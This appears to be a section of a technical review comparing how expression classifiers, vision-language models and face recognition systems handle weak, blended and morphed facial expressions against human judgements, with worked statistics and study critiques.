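Michelson and colleagues reached up to 0.78 by training a new classifier on the internal features of an expression network and a face recognition network. The comparison is less even because the new classifier had learned from labelled pictures of winners and losers.

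The correct answer in this test was whether the player had won or lost the point, not which expression the face showed. A winner who screams with clenched teeth and closed eyes may look furious to anyone who sees only the face. Such a face also differs from a posed smile in its whole pattern of movement, not just in intensity.

The tennis faces therefore show that very intense expressions can be hard to classify, but they don't show that a classifier's accuracy falls at the top of a morph continuum. To test whether it does, an experimenter could extend a neutral-to-emotion series past 100% and plot the raw proportion of correct answers at each level.

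### Newer software

FaceReader 9.0, a recent version, did poorly on expressions made by people with no acting preparation. In *Emotsionaalsete näoväljenduste äratundmise võrdlus inimhindajate ja FaceReader masinõppe tarkvara vahel*, a student research paper from the University of Tartu, Viisileht (2025) tested it on 294 clips, each about one second long, of 99 such people copying photographs of happy, fearful and disgusted faces.

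| Expression | FaceReader 9.0 correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 96.9% | 82.7% |
| Disgust | 11.3% | 61.9% |
| Fear | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| All clips | 37.4% | 54.4% |

The near-perfect result for happiness is less impressive than it looks because FaceReader's average score for happiness was higher than for any other emotion on all three kinds of clip, including the fearful and disgusted ones. A program biased towards "happy" will get most happy faces right whether or not it is sensitive to weak smiles. Viisileht also took the highest-scoring emotion as FaceReader's answer and excluded its neutral score, as Krumhuber and colleagues had done with FACET.

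Viisileht did not grade the clips by intensity, so the results give no intensity threshold, but they make it unsafe to assume that newer software has solved the problem Yitzhak and colleagues found. The paper also cites two earlier comparisons that bear on the disagreement between studies. In the 2020 comparison, eight programs averaged 54% correct and people 72%, which is much less favourable to software than the finding that FACET was level with people. In the 2021 comparison, FaceReader 8.0 was 97% accurate overall on standard pictures but did worst on neutral and surprised faces. If FaceReader had a bias towards "neutral" in 2015, version 8.0 may no longer have had it.

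Networks designed for subtle faces often have a task other than naming a weak emotion. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review of the field, lists estimating expression intensity and recognizing micro-expressions as separate tasks. Micro-expressions are subtle, brief and involuntary, and involve small movements in one part of the face. A model's accuracy on micro-expressions does not give an intensity threshold, since a face may be hard to read because the expression is brief or because only a small area moves.

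Intensity estimators predict how strong a movement or expression is. *Capturing Dynamics* (2026), which introduces a dataset of graded expressions, describes the usual human reference as a five-level scale, from A to E, for each facial movement. It warns that uneven light and sensor noise can distort intensity judgements from still images. An estimator could put ten morphs of an angry face in the correct order without being able to tell faint anger from faint disgust. Its users would still need to measure how intense an expression must be before it names the emotion correctly.

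None of these comparisons fitted a psychometric function to a classifier's correct answers. The test with the finest intensity steps used FACET 6.1 in 2018, and the three-level test of open-source models dates from 2022. Neither set of figures should be applied to FaceReader 9.0 or to a network released since. The KDEF-dyn continua are freely available to researchers and would suit a new test of many programs, but a test of FaceReader would need different faces because Noldus trained an earlier version on the KDEF photographs.

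## Expression classifiers on blends of two emotions

Some classifiers switch from one emotion to another at nearly the same morph level as people do. Others label a face negative until it has a clear smile, and one commercial program still labeled smiling faces happy when the eyes were angry.

### How a morph series crosses a category boundary

A classifier typically turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and combines them into a logit *o* for each emotion. The softmax formula then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

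$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$

If the readout picks the most probable emotion, the category boundary between happiness and fear is the set of faces for which those two emotions tie for the highest probability. A happy-to-fearful morph series starts on one side of this boundary and ends on the other. The morph level at which it crosses is the classifier's point of subjective equality for that series.

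Suppose that the fear logit minus the happiness logit is 12*a* − 5.4, where *a* is the morph level as a proportion. The difference is zero at 45%, so the classifier outputs "happy" below that level and "fearful" above it. If these are the only two options, the probability of fear is 14% at a morph level of 30%, 50% at 45% and 86% at 60%. The difference changes linearly with morph level, but softmax converts it into an S-shaped probability curve, so the shape of the curve does not prove that the features change abruptly at the boundary.

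A third emotion can also be the most probable answer for part of a series. If the surprise logit minus the happiness logit is 4*a* − 1, surprise is the most probable answer when *a* is between 25% and 55%, so the series crosses two boundaries. Some theories predict the same for people, because they place surprise between happiness and fear on a two-dimensional map of expressions.

### EMPATH

Dailey, Cottrell and colleagues (2002), in *EMPATH*, built a small network to test whether one system could produce both the sharp choices and the graded mixtures that people report. The first layer measures edges of different sizes and orientations across the face, producing 40,600 values. The second compresses these into 50 numbers that capture most of the variation among the training photographs. Only the last layer learns from emotion labels, and it gives a probability for each of six emotions.

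The photographs showed 14 actors posing standard expressions. The researchers trained each network on 12 actors, used a thirteenth to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the fourteenth. The networks were right 90% of the time on average, compared with 92% for people. The networks received only the "correct" label for each face, so they could not have copied people's confusions from the training data.

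To test blends, Dailey and colleagues used the 13 networks that had never trained on the actor J. J. They morphed his six expressions in all 15 pairs, at levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. They compared the networks' probabilities with the answers that Andrew Young and colleagues had collected from people in 1997, using morphs of the same actor. The correlation was 0.94. The networks switched abruptly between emotions, as people did. A third emotion intruded on four of the 15 series for the networks and on two for people. All four of the networks' intrusions involved fear, which the networks recognised only 67% of the time even at full strength.

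The correlation of 0.94 is less impressive than the abrupt switches, because a rule with no sharp boundary could also correlate highly with people's answers. Suppose people call the five morphs in a series happy 98%, 95%, 50%, 5% and 2% of the time, and otherwise name the other endpoint. A rule that followed the mixing proportions would label them happy 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time. Across all six labels, its answers would correlate with people's at about 0.97, largely because both would almost never choose the four emotions that aren't in the blend.

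People answer more slowly near the boundary between two emotions, and the networks' uncertainty (1 minus the highest output probability) correlated with those response times at 0.68. When Young and colleagues also asked for second and third choices, people could detect the weaker emotion in a 30% blend. The networks' second and third highest outputs contained almost the same information. A classifier that looks categorical from its first choice alone can therefore look graded when its second and third choices are included.

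Categorical perception also requires that people tell two faces apart more easily when the faces lie on opposite sides of a category boundary, as they did in the 1997 experiments. A common explanation is that emotion labels influence what people see. Dailey and colleagues tested this by measuring how differently each layer of the network represented two neighbouring morphs and comparing those differences with people's accuracy at telling the morphs apart.

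| Stage of the network | Correlation with people's ability to tell morphs apart |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.35 |
| Edge measurements | 0.52 |
| Compressed description | 0.65 |
| Emotion probabilities | 0.41 |

The compressed description matched people best, and the emotion probabilities added nothing significant to it. The network formed this description without labels, yet the description still changed faster in the middle of a series than near the full expressions. Better discrimination at a boundary can therefore arise from the faces themselves, without any labelling. The ranking of the layers is provisional because it depends on 30 pairs of pictures of one man. The 95% interval for the best correlation is roughly 0.38 to 0.82, which includes the values for the edge measurements and the emotion probabilities.

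An earlier system from Dailey and colleagues' group is a partial counterexample to their expectation that any reasonable model would give similar results. *A Simple Neural Network Models Categorical Perception of Facial Expressions* compared that system with people on pixel averages, which blend two photographs without aligning the features. According to Dailey and colleagues, the system could not reproduce people's sharp boundaries on true morphs because its simpler filters responded too strongly when features moved.

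### A network trained to recognise people

EMPATH was trained on emotion labels, but a network can pick up information about expressions without them. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network*, examined VGG-Face, a network trained on more than two million images to identify 2,622 people. They showed it 104 people with six expressions each and found that 1,259 of the 100,352 units in one late layer responded to the expression but not to the person's identity.

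The researchers then trained a separate, simple classifier to name expressions from the activity of these units. It was right 68% of the time on a new collection of posed faces, compared with 73% for people. On 4,800 everyday photographs, it was right 30% of the time, compared with 47% for people. The classifier also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as confusing fear with surprise and calling disgusted faces angry.

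For the blends, Zhou and colleagues used seven continua: happiness to anger, happiness to fear, happiness to sadness, anger to disgust, anger to fear, disgust to fear, and disgust to sadness. For each continuum, they trained a two-way classifier on the endpoint expressions and recorded how often it chose one emotion over the other at each morph level. All seven curves were S-shaped, and a logistic curve fitted them better than a straight line or a quadratic.

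Zhou and colleagues interpret the S-shape as human-like categorical perception, but the test is easy to pass. Each classifier had learned to separate the endpoints, so it was likely to answer correctly near both ends and switch somewhere between them. If the switching levels for different actors cluster around the middle, pooling the actors gives an S-shaped curve even if nothing inside the network changes abruptly. A straight line would require switching levels spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The curves also don't show whether the network distinguished faces better when they were on opposite sides of the boundary, only where the classifiers switched.

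The comparison with two control networks is more informative. One had almost the same design but had learned to recognise objects, and the other was untrained, with random settings. Both contained units that responded to expressions, but neither reliably reproduced the human-like confusions and S-shaped curves. Zhou and colleagues conclude that experience with faces is necessary for human-like expression perception. However, the control networks' units may have carried less information about expressions, which would scatter the switching levels and flatten the curves. Their much lower accuracy on the everyday photographs is consistent with this explanation.

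### Happy and sad faces compared with 50 people

Ying, Li and Chen (2023), in *Using Human-like Mechanism to Weaken Effect of Pre-training Weight Bias*, measured where networks switch between positive and negative labels. They took four older networks, trained each on either objects or faces, and then retrained the final layers to label photographs as positive or negative. They also built FE-AlexNet, a variant of one network with a different final stage that weights some features more heavily than others.

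The test faces were 21 morphs of one average female face, going from sad through neutral to happy in steps of 5%. The 50% morph was a neutral face rather than a mixture of sadness and happiness. Fifty people judged seven of these faces 30 times each, choosing "happy" or "sad". Their average point of subjective equality, where they were equally likely to choose either answer, was 53.2%, or about 6% of the way from neutral to a full smile.

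| Network | First trained on objects | First trained on faces |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | no crossing | 67.0% |
| VGG11 | 70.1% | 71.4% |
| VGG13 | 49.4% | 71.5% |
| VGG16 | 70.3% | 62.2% |
| FE-AlexNet | 50.1% | 66.3% |

Most of the networks needed a smile of about 24% to 43% intensity before "positive" became the more probable answer. Their results may differ from people's partly because the networks' "negative" label covered anger, fear and disgust as well as sadness, whereas people could only answer "happy" or "sad".

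Ying and colleagues report that every usable network except the object-trained FE-AlexNet differed significantly from people. This appears to be wrong for the object-trained VGG13. They print *p* < 0.001, but their *t* value of −2.116 with 49 degrees of freedom gives a *p* of about 0.04 before correction for multiple tests and about 0.35 after it. The two networks closest to the human average were both trained on objects first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on faces makes a network's boundary more human.

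These tests also compare each network with the average person, not with the range of individuals. The standard error of 1.8 points implies that individual people's points of subjective equality had a standard deviation of nearly 13 points. If those points are normally distributed, about 7% of people would switch at a higher level than the most extreme network, which switched at 71.5%. Seven of the nine usable networks differ clearly from the average, but an unusual person could have the same switch point as any one of them. All the results come from a single face, so they could change with another.

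### Smiles with eyes that do not match

In *Discrimination between smiling faces*, Del Líbano, Calvo and colleagues (2018) kept the smiling lower half of each face fixed and morphed only the upper half, from happy eyes to angry, fearful, disgusted, sad, surprised or neutral ones, in steps of 10%. One hundred students judged whether the resulting faces of 24 actors looked happy. The researchers also ran FACET 6.1, the program used in the KDEF-dyn validation, on the same pictures.

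| Eyes above the smile | People rated the face less happy than a fully happy one | Most people answered "not happy" | FACET's joy score fell below its score for a fully happy face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Fearful | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Disgusted | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Sad | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Surprised | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| Neutral | 50% | 100% | never |

The percentages are the lowest intensity of the non-happy eyes at which the difference was statistically significant. The first and last columns depend on how much the answers or scores varied between actors, so the gaps between them do not measure sensitivity exactly. The middle column is stronger evidence. Most people rejected a smile with angry eyes once the eyes reached 60% intensity, but FACET classified none of the blends as "not happy", even at 100%. A stricter cut-off for joy might have rejected some blends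 with emotional eyes, but it would not have helped with neutral eyes, because FACET's scores for those faces did not differ reliably from its scores for fully happy ones.

FACET's joy score depended most on the raised lip corners, which were the same in every blend. The changes across the series therefore had little effect on the score, and the series never reached the boundary. The upper half of the face did somewhat affect how FACET scored the mouth. The score for raised lip corners fell from 4.3 to between 3.6 and 3.7 for five of the six kinds of blend, although the researchers had left the lower half of the face unchanged.

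The students had an advantage over FACET because 168 of the 192 pictures each student saw contained a smile, so they could learn that only the eyes were useful. Del Líbano and colleagues acknowledge this. A fairer test would also vary the mouths.

They also suggest that people rely on the emotional impression of the whole face, because judgements of happiness correlated at 0.91 with another group's ratings of how positive the faces looked. But asking whether a face looks happy is nearly the same as asking how positive it looks, so the correlation is weak evidence about how people judge happiness.

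### Faces generated at a classifier's boundary

Deng and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with faces their diffusion model had generated for the boundary between two target emotions and testing whether people disagreed about them too. One hundred online participants saw each face for a fifth of a second and chose among six emotions. The researchers kept the 66 who scored above 70% on check trials. The dataset, varEmotion, contains 22,450 answers to 1,678 images, or about 13 per image.

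Deng and colleagues sorted the images into three groups:

- **Success:** the two target emotions received more than 60% of the answers between them, and each received more than 25%.
- **Bias:** the two targets received more than 60% between them, but one of them received less than 25%.
- **Failure:** the two targets received less than 60% between them.

Nearly 80% of the images were successes or biases, so people usually chose one of the intended emotions. If they had answered at random, only about 3% of images with 13 answers would have passed the 60% mark.

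The 80% figure combines successes and biases, but only the successes are evidence that people and the classifier share a boundary. If the targets were anger and fear and all 13 people answered "anger", the image would count as a bias and contribute to the 80%, even though nobody disagreed. An ordinary photograph of an angry face would probably also count as a bias. The paper's text doesn't give a separate percentage for success, so the 80% could equally be 70% success and 10% bias, or the reverse.

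Even the success share would be imprecise, because 13 answers are too few to classify an image reliably. If 30% of all people would call a face fearful and 70% angry, the image should count as a success. But in a sample of 13, the minority answer would fall below 25% about 42% of the time, and the image would wrongly count as a bias. A face that 15% would call fearful and 85% angry would wrongly count as a success about 12% of the time.

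Deng and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the answers to each image, a measure of disagreement that is zero when everyone agrees. Most values were between 0.5 and 2.0, which suggests substantial disagreement, since an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 if the unit is bits. This range is better evidence than the result they emphasise, that entropy was above zero for the vast majority of images, because one dissenting answer is enough to raise it above zero. Even if 95% of people would give the same answer to a face, about half of all samples of 13 would contain at least one dissenter. It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the boundary, because the researchers describe no comparison set of generated faces that the classifier found easy. Brief exposure and odd-looking images could also make people disagree.

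A more direct test compares the images that make a network most uncertain with those that divide people most. For DAN, one of three networks that the researchers compared with people, the rank correlation between the network's uncertainty and people's disagreement, both measured as entropy, was only 0.26. The images were all chosen for their ambiguity, which probably lowered the correlation by leaving out easy faces. After the researchers trained DAN on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.85. The same training improved the three networks' predictions of people's answers by 5%, 14% and 35%. The networks could evidently learn where people disagree, but at least two of them had started with boundaries noticeably different from people's.

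### Matching boundaries and shared mechanisms

When a classifier's boundary matches people's on a morph series, its answers can help predict what people will call similar faces. The match also shows that people's answers do not require any process the classifier lacks. Dailey and colleagues make this second claim for EMPATH, which reproduced several human effects without having emotions. But they say they have not proved that any particular part of their design is necessary, and they expect networks with quite different parts to behave the same way. If they are right, we cannot tell from the boundary which of those networks works most like a person.

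Ordinary morphs make the problem worse because every feature changes at once. On a sad-to-happy morph series, a classifier that uses only the mouth and one that uses only the eyes could both switch at 50%, where people do. Given a smiling mouth under sad eyes, the first would label the face "happy" and the second "sad".

Ying and colleagues covered parts of the test faces. With the mouth hidden, the object-trained FE-AlexNet had a point of subjective equality of 53.2%, the same as the average for people who had seen the whole face. With the nose hidden, the point was 18.6%, and with the eyes hidden, the model's curve gave no usable value. The match with the mouth hidden looks like a coincidence, since nothing suggests that people ignore the mouth when they judge a smile.

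Experiments that separate the facial features can rule out more explanations. Researchers could cover the same part of the face for people and for the classifier, then compare how far each boundary moves. They could also pair one emotion's eyes with another's mouth, as Del Líbano and colleagues did. A third option is to find faces on which two classifiers with the same boundary disagree, and ask people to judge them. Researchers have used these "controversial" images to compare models of object recognition, and the method also works for facial identity. A classifier that agreed with people on all these faces would be a more credible model of how they read expressions.

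## Vision-language models and the way their answers are read

In an October 2026 study, eleven vision-language models (VLMs) rated faces in writing, and their ratings agreed with psychology experts less well than the experts agreed with one another. When the researchers instead read the probability of the word "yes", the same models agreed with an expert better than a second expert did. An ordinary classifier scores every label on a fixed list, but a VLM answers in text, so the experimenter has to choose both what to ask and how to read the answer. Either choice can change a failure threshold.

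### Three ways to read an answer

A VLM generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and outputs one of them, often the most probable. If asked "Does this face express fear?", a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.18, "no" 0.72 and all other tokens combined 0.10.

The usual readout is parsed text, in which software searches the finished reply for a label or a rating. This model would print "no", and the 0.18 would disappear. Another readout asks for a rating in a single digit, such as 0 to 7, and takes the digit that the model prints. (The experimenter can also average the digits, weighted by their probabilities. If 0 has a probability of 0.6, 1 has 0.3 and 2 has 0.1, the model prints 0 but the weighted average is 0.5.) The third readout compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the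 first token of the answer:

$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}} = \frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.72} = 0.20$

A model's written answer can be hard to parse even when the question is simple. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to choose one label for each of 11,072 photographs. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 62% correct. Three models followed the requested answer format so poorly that the researchers needed more elaborate rules to extract their answers.

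GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right only 23% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these errors to blurry pictures, which the two models tended to call "neutral". But GPT-4o scored 1.4% on happiness, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82% on the same pictures, so the pictures evidently contained enough information to recognise a smile. We cannot tell from the answer "neutral" whether GPT-4o failed to detect the smiles or detected them but was biased against naming an emotion.

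### A benchmark that demanded 25 emotions

*EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much finer test. Its evaluation set, EmoNet-Face-HQ, contains 2,500 portraits made by image generators. Four psychology experts rated each portrait on 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7 (strongest). These go well beyond the standard six emotions to include relief, envy, fatigue and intoxication. The ratings are graded, but the faces do not change in known steps, so the benchmark cannot give a failure threshold directly.

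It measures agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$

$D_o$ is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same face. $D_e$ is the average squared difference after pairing their scores at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random pairing.

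Suppose two experts rate ten faces for anger. One gives eight faces 0 and the last two 4 and 6. The other gives seven faces 0 and the last three 2, 4 and 3. They differ by 2 points on one face and 3 on another, so $D_o$ is (4 + 9)/10, or 1.3. Random pairing would give 6.3, and kappa is 1 − 1.3/6.3, or 0.79. A rater who answered 0 every time would match the first expert on eight of the ten faces but have a kappa of 0.

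The real experts agreed far less than these two. Their average kappa was only 0.20 across the 40 emotions, partly because many of the categories are close in meaning. In their re-measurement of the benchmark, Hallmen and colleagues therefore concentrated on the five emotions with the most reliable ratings: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and thankfulness. They fixed this list before scoring any model. The experts' average kappa on these five was 0.468. (Fear narrowly missed the list.)

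The original benchmark found that VLMs, on average, did not reliably beat random guessing. One of its prompts required ratings for exactly 25 emotions per face but also required the model to omit any emotion it would rate 0. The experts marked only about eight emotions as present in a typical portrait. A model that detected three would have to make up ratings for 22 more, which were then scored against the experts' zeros. If a reply had the wrong number of emotions, the software discarded it and sent the prompt again, up to 20 times.

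Under this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned 25 emotions for every face and had a kappa of −0.001 on the five reliable categories. With another prompt that did not fix the number, it returned about five per face, and its kappa rose to 0.432. The second prompt also included worked examples and a request for justifications, so the change in the number of emotions may not explain the whole improvement.

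Results from other models show that the prompt was not the only cause of low scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a kappa of 0.000 even with the second prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached a kappa of 0.527, although the number of emotions it gave varied from face to face instead of being the required 25.

### One question per emotion

Hallmen and colleagues ran eleven open-weight models, with 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters, so they could read the token probabilities. For parsed text, each model wrote a list of ratings under two prompts, only one of which required 25 emotions, and the researchers kept the better result. For the probability readout, each model answered 40 separate questions about each face, in the form "Does this face express X?".

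The researchers used rank to convert each probability, P(yes), to a rating from 0 to 7. If 80% of the experts' anger ratings were 0 and the next 5% were 1, the 80% of faces with the lowest P(yes) for anger would receive a 0 and the next 5% a 1. They fitted this mapping on half of the images and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. They put the parsed ratings through the same procedure.

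One portrait illustrates what a written list can miss. Gemma-4-12B listed ten emotions but not elation, which three of the four experts had marked as present. Its P(yes) for elation was only 0.011, but that was higher than on 84% of the portraits.

| Compared with an individual expert | Average kappa, five reliable emotions |
|---|---|
| Eleven VLMs, parsed text | 0.425 |
| A second expert | 0.468 |
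| Eleven VLMs, probability of "yes" | 0.553 |
| The benchmark's specially trained model (small version) | 0.555 |
| The average of three other experts | 0.563 |

All eleven models improved, and all of them agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did. Three significantly outperformed the small version of the benchmark's own model, although they weren't trained on the benchmark's data.

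Agreeing with an expert better than a second expert does is a fairly modest achievement. Each expert has individual rating habits, and a model that predicts the typical opinion can agree with everyone quite well without detecting anything the experts miss. Averaging three experts cancels some of those habits, so the three-expert average in the last row is a stricter standard. The VLMs' mean kappa was 0.543 when scored on the same terms as that average, with one model significantly above the standard and six significantly below it. The models were also weaker on anger than on the other four emotions. Their average kappa for anger was 0.458, compared with 0.468 between experts.

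### Where the improvement comes from

The probability readout could be better because it orders the faces more accurately, or because it separates faces that are tied at 0 in a written list. To distinguish these two effects, Hallmen and colleagues reduced each model's probabilities to the same levels and ties as its written ratings, which gave a kappa of 0.478. Better ordering therefore accounted for about 40% of the improvement over parsed text, and finer resolution accounted for the other 60%.

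They also used 500 of the portraits to test whether the questions or the probabilities mattered more. Asking about one emotion at a time and taking the printed digit raised kappa by 0.059 over the written list, to 0.472. Averaging the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, raised it to 0.521. P(yes) gave 0.527, which was not reliably different from the weighted average. Asking separate questions and reading probabilities contributed about equally to the improvement, and a yes/no question had no special advantage over a digit.

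Printed yes/no answers did worse than the written list, with a kappa of 0.362 against 0.425 on the full set, because two levels cannot express intensity. The average of 16 sampled written replies scored about the same as the original parsed text.

A weak expression can raise P(yes), the probability the model gives to "yes", well before the expression is strong enough to change the printed answer. A low cut-off on P(yes) can therefore give a much lower failure threshold than the printed answer does. Someone using the model through a chat window gets only the higher threshold, because they can't see the probabilities.

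### Limits of the probability readout

The conversion by rank is the main obstacle to using these results outside the benchmark, because a user with one photograph and no collection of expert-rated faces has nothing to rank it against. When Hallmen and colleagues instead multiplied P(yes) by 7 and rounded it, the advantage over parsed text shrank from 0.128 to 0.021. Only two models then scored significantly above the agreement between two experts. The probabilities ranked the faces well but were poor measures of intensity on their own.

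The readout also depended on starting every answer with "Answer:". Without this prefix, three reasoning models began their replies with other text, so "yes" and "no" had a combined probability of less than one in a million. P(yes) would then compare two answers that the model was almost certain not to give. Checking the combined probability catches this failure but can miss others. Without the prefix, Gemma-3-4b's combined probability was 96.5%, but its kappa was 0.139 lower than with the prefix.

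The faces were synthetic, and the improvement was much smaller on real ones. For real faces, the researchers used FACES, which has 2,052 photographs of 171 people posing five emotions and a neutral expression. Choosing the expression with the highest P(yes) was 3 percentage points more accurate on average than parsing a one-word answer. Six models improved significantly and two got worse. Without the neutral faces and the neutral option, choosing by P(yes) was 1.8 points less accurate on average than parsing. FACES has a single correct label per photograph, so this comparison did not test whether the readout measures intensity better on real faces.

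### Fitting a psychometric function to "yes" and "no"

Contrast sensitivity experiments come closer to a true threshold measurement. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed VLMs grey noise patterns, ranging from coarse to fine, at contrasts from 0 to 0.8 and asked whether the image contained a pattern. They used ten different noise images for each combination of contrast, coarseness and question wording. They then fitted a Weibull function to the proportion of "yes" answers and took the contrast at 50% "yes" as the threshold.

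The procedure needs only the printed answers, so it also works for commercial models that do not report probabilities. The curve is smooth because the ten images differ, just as a classifier's curve is smooth when an experimenter pools different actors. No model matched people in both the shape and level of sensitivity. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the most human-like shape across coarse and fine patterns, with a correlation of 0.86, but one of the largest errors in level.

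The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 25 wordings of the question. The InternVL2.5 models often changed their answers between wordings, while LLaVA-1.5 was more consistent. Some of the variation is reasonable because the wordings were not all equivalent. For example, "Is there a noise on the image?" and "Is there a composition on the image?" are different questions, especially when the image consists of noise. Consistency also doesn't prove good vision, since a model that always answered "yes" would be perfectly consistent.

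Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also left out the guess rate and the lapse rate, so their curve has to start at 0% "yes" and end at 100%. That is a poor assumption for a model that reports patterns in blank images. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 30% of blank images, and the Weibull function for what it detects has a shape parameter of 3. Its "yes" answers reach 50% at a contrast about a fifth lower than they would without false alarms, although it detects patterns no better.

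In two InternVL3 models, the thresholds predicted more than the answers used to measure them. Noise added to ordinary photographs reduced accuracy most when it was at the level of coarseness where the model was most sensitive, and removing detail at that level had a similar effect. A threshold measured through text can evidently reflect how a model processes images, although two models from one family are a small sample.

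### Emotion intensity in video

VLMs that process video and sound can also rate emotional intensity. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (first posted in December 2025), Licht (2026) used the probability-weighted digit on two sets of recordings. One contained actors speaking a scripted sentence with normal or strong emotion, and the other came from debates in the Canadian House of Commons.

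On the clips of actors, the best model was Qwen 3 Omni, whose scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.715 after it had seen five rated examples. Its typical error was 13.4% of the scale, barely better than the 14.5% from giving every clip the average rating. Gemini 3 Flash correlated at 0.671, but its error of 20.5% was worse than that constant guess. Like the VLMs on still portraits, these models ranked the clips fairly well but often scored them too high or too low.

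In the parliamentary recordings, the highest correlation was only 0.456. Masking the background and cleaning up the sound did not systematically help. The task also included voices and body movements, so neither result shows how faint a facial expression can be before a model misses it.

Licht found that the probability readout can add little when a model reasons before answering, because the model tends to put nearly all its probability on one digit. The weighted average is then almost identical to the printed answer. Gemini 3 Flash, whose reasoning users cannot switch off completely, gave scores clustered around whole numbers.

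Most of the models also underestimated men's intensity more than women's. One version of Qwen 3 Omni rated male actors too low by an average of 16% of the scale, compared with 8% for female actors. If a single cut-off were applied to its scores, a man would need a stronger display than a woman to reach it. The comparison relies on human ratings, which may also have a gender bias.

### A test on morphed expressions

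A search of arXiv, PubMed and the web found no 2026 test of a VLM on morphed expressions. The closest study, *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026), used computer-generated faces morphed to look more or less competent or trustworthy. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose between two versions of a face that were 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations apart in these features. All four models showed biases like those of people, who also judge character from faces without good reason. The results suggest that VLMs can respond to graded changes in a face, but three distances are too few to locate a threshold, and character judgements have no correct answer.

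The methods for a direct test on expressions already exist. The KDEF-dyn continua provide 7,440 images, but VLMs may have learned from these well-known photographs, so the experimenter should add some new actors. For each KDEF-dyn image, the model would answer a separate yes/no question about each of the six emotions, worded five ways with the same meaning. That makes 223,200 questions, a little over twice as many as Hallmen and colleagues put to each model. For every answer, the experimenter would record the printed word, P(yes) and the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

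The printed answers would show the intensity at which a user sees the emotion reported. The experimenter would plot the share of actors for whom the model outputs "yes" at each intensity, alongside its "yes" rate on neutral faces, so that a general tendency to output "yes" isn't mistaken for recognition of the emotion. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) uses a similar control for yes/no questions, subtracting the rate of "illusion" answers on images that contain no illusion.

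The experimenter could measure sensitivity while limiting the influence of morphing artefacts by comparing P(yes) for each fearful morph with P(yes) for a blend of two neutral photographs of the same actor at the same morph level. The share of actors for whom the fearful morph scores higher should start near 50% and rise with intensity. A 75% criterion would then make sense, as it does in the two-picture task for people. Tiny differences would no longer guarantee success, because two neutral photographs also differ slightly.

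In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) describe a method that could be used for blends of two emotions. They tested people and eight image classifiers on generated pictures between a duck and a rabbit, and suggest extending the work to VLMs. They kept only the classifier's probabilities for the two animals and rescaled them to add up to 1. If "rabbit" then had a probability of 0.7, a simulated observer had a 70% chance of answering "rabbit". They fitted the same logistic curve to the answers of people and simulated observers to find a point of subjective equality for each. The classifiers favoured "rabbit" more than people did.

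The simulated slopes are harder to compare with human ones. Halving all of a model's logits halves the slope of the logistic curve without moving the point of subjective equality. A change in the model's confidence would therefore look like a loss of sensitivity, even though every preferred answer stayed the same.

The experimenter should also ask some open questions, such as "What expression does this face show?". *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), which examines psychological questionnaires for language models, cites evidence that forced-choice prompts produce different answers from unconstrained ones.

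People should see the same images and answer the same questions as the model. If comparing the model's P(yes) values gave a fear threshold near the 14% that people achieve with two pictures, but its printed answer changed to "yes" only at 50%, its probabilities would contain information about weak fear that its text leaves out. An operator who reads only the text would miss most of the weakly fearful faces.

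## Face recognition systems on altered and blended identities

Closed eyes or a blurred photograph can cause a false non-match, in which a face recognition system rejects the right person. A photograph that blends two people can cause the opposite error, because the system may accept it as a picture of either one. Developers have greatly reduced false non-matches since 2017, but in 2026 even the most accurate systems were still highly vulnerable to blends.

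### How much change a system tolerates

In 2018, Richard Webster and colleagues applied the PsyPhy approach to five face recognition algorithms. VGG-Face, FaceNet and OpenFace were deep networks trained on large collections of photographs. The fourth, slmsimple, was a three-layer network found by searching through random settings. OpenBR used hand-designed features.

The researchers first removed people whom an algorithm already confused with others, so that those errors would not be mistaken for effects of the alterations. A program compared every face in the starting set with every other, applied a trial cut-off and listed the errors. It then removed the person involved in the most errors and repeated this until no errors remained. If an algorithm confused Carl with Dina, Emma and Frank, for example, removing only Carl would clear all three errors. The program searched for the best cut-off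 in 250 rounds, favouring cut-offs that removed few people and, among those, the higher ones.

The researchers started with 1,000 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection on which the best algorithms of the time made almost no errors. They kept all 1,000 for every algorithm except OpenBR. For each kind of damage, such as blur, noise, a partly covered face or a change in contrast, they made versions at 200 levels, as in the PsyPhy tests on objects. They also used FaceGen to change the expressions of rendered heads in 50 steps, and kept 206 of the 220 heads for each algorithm. The item-response curves show the share of people whose altered image still matched their original at each level, and the rest are false non-matches.

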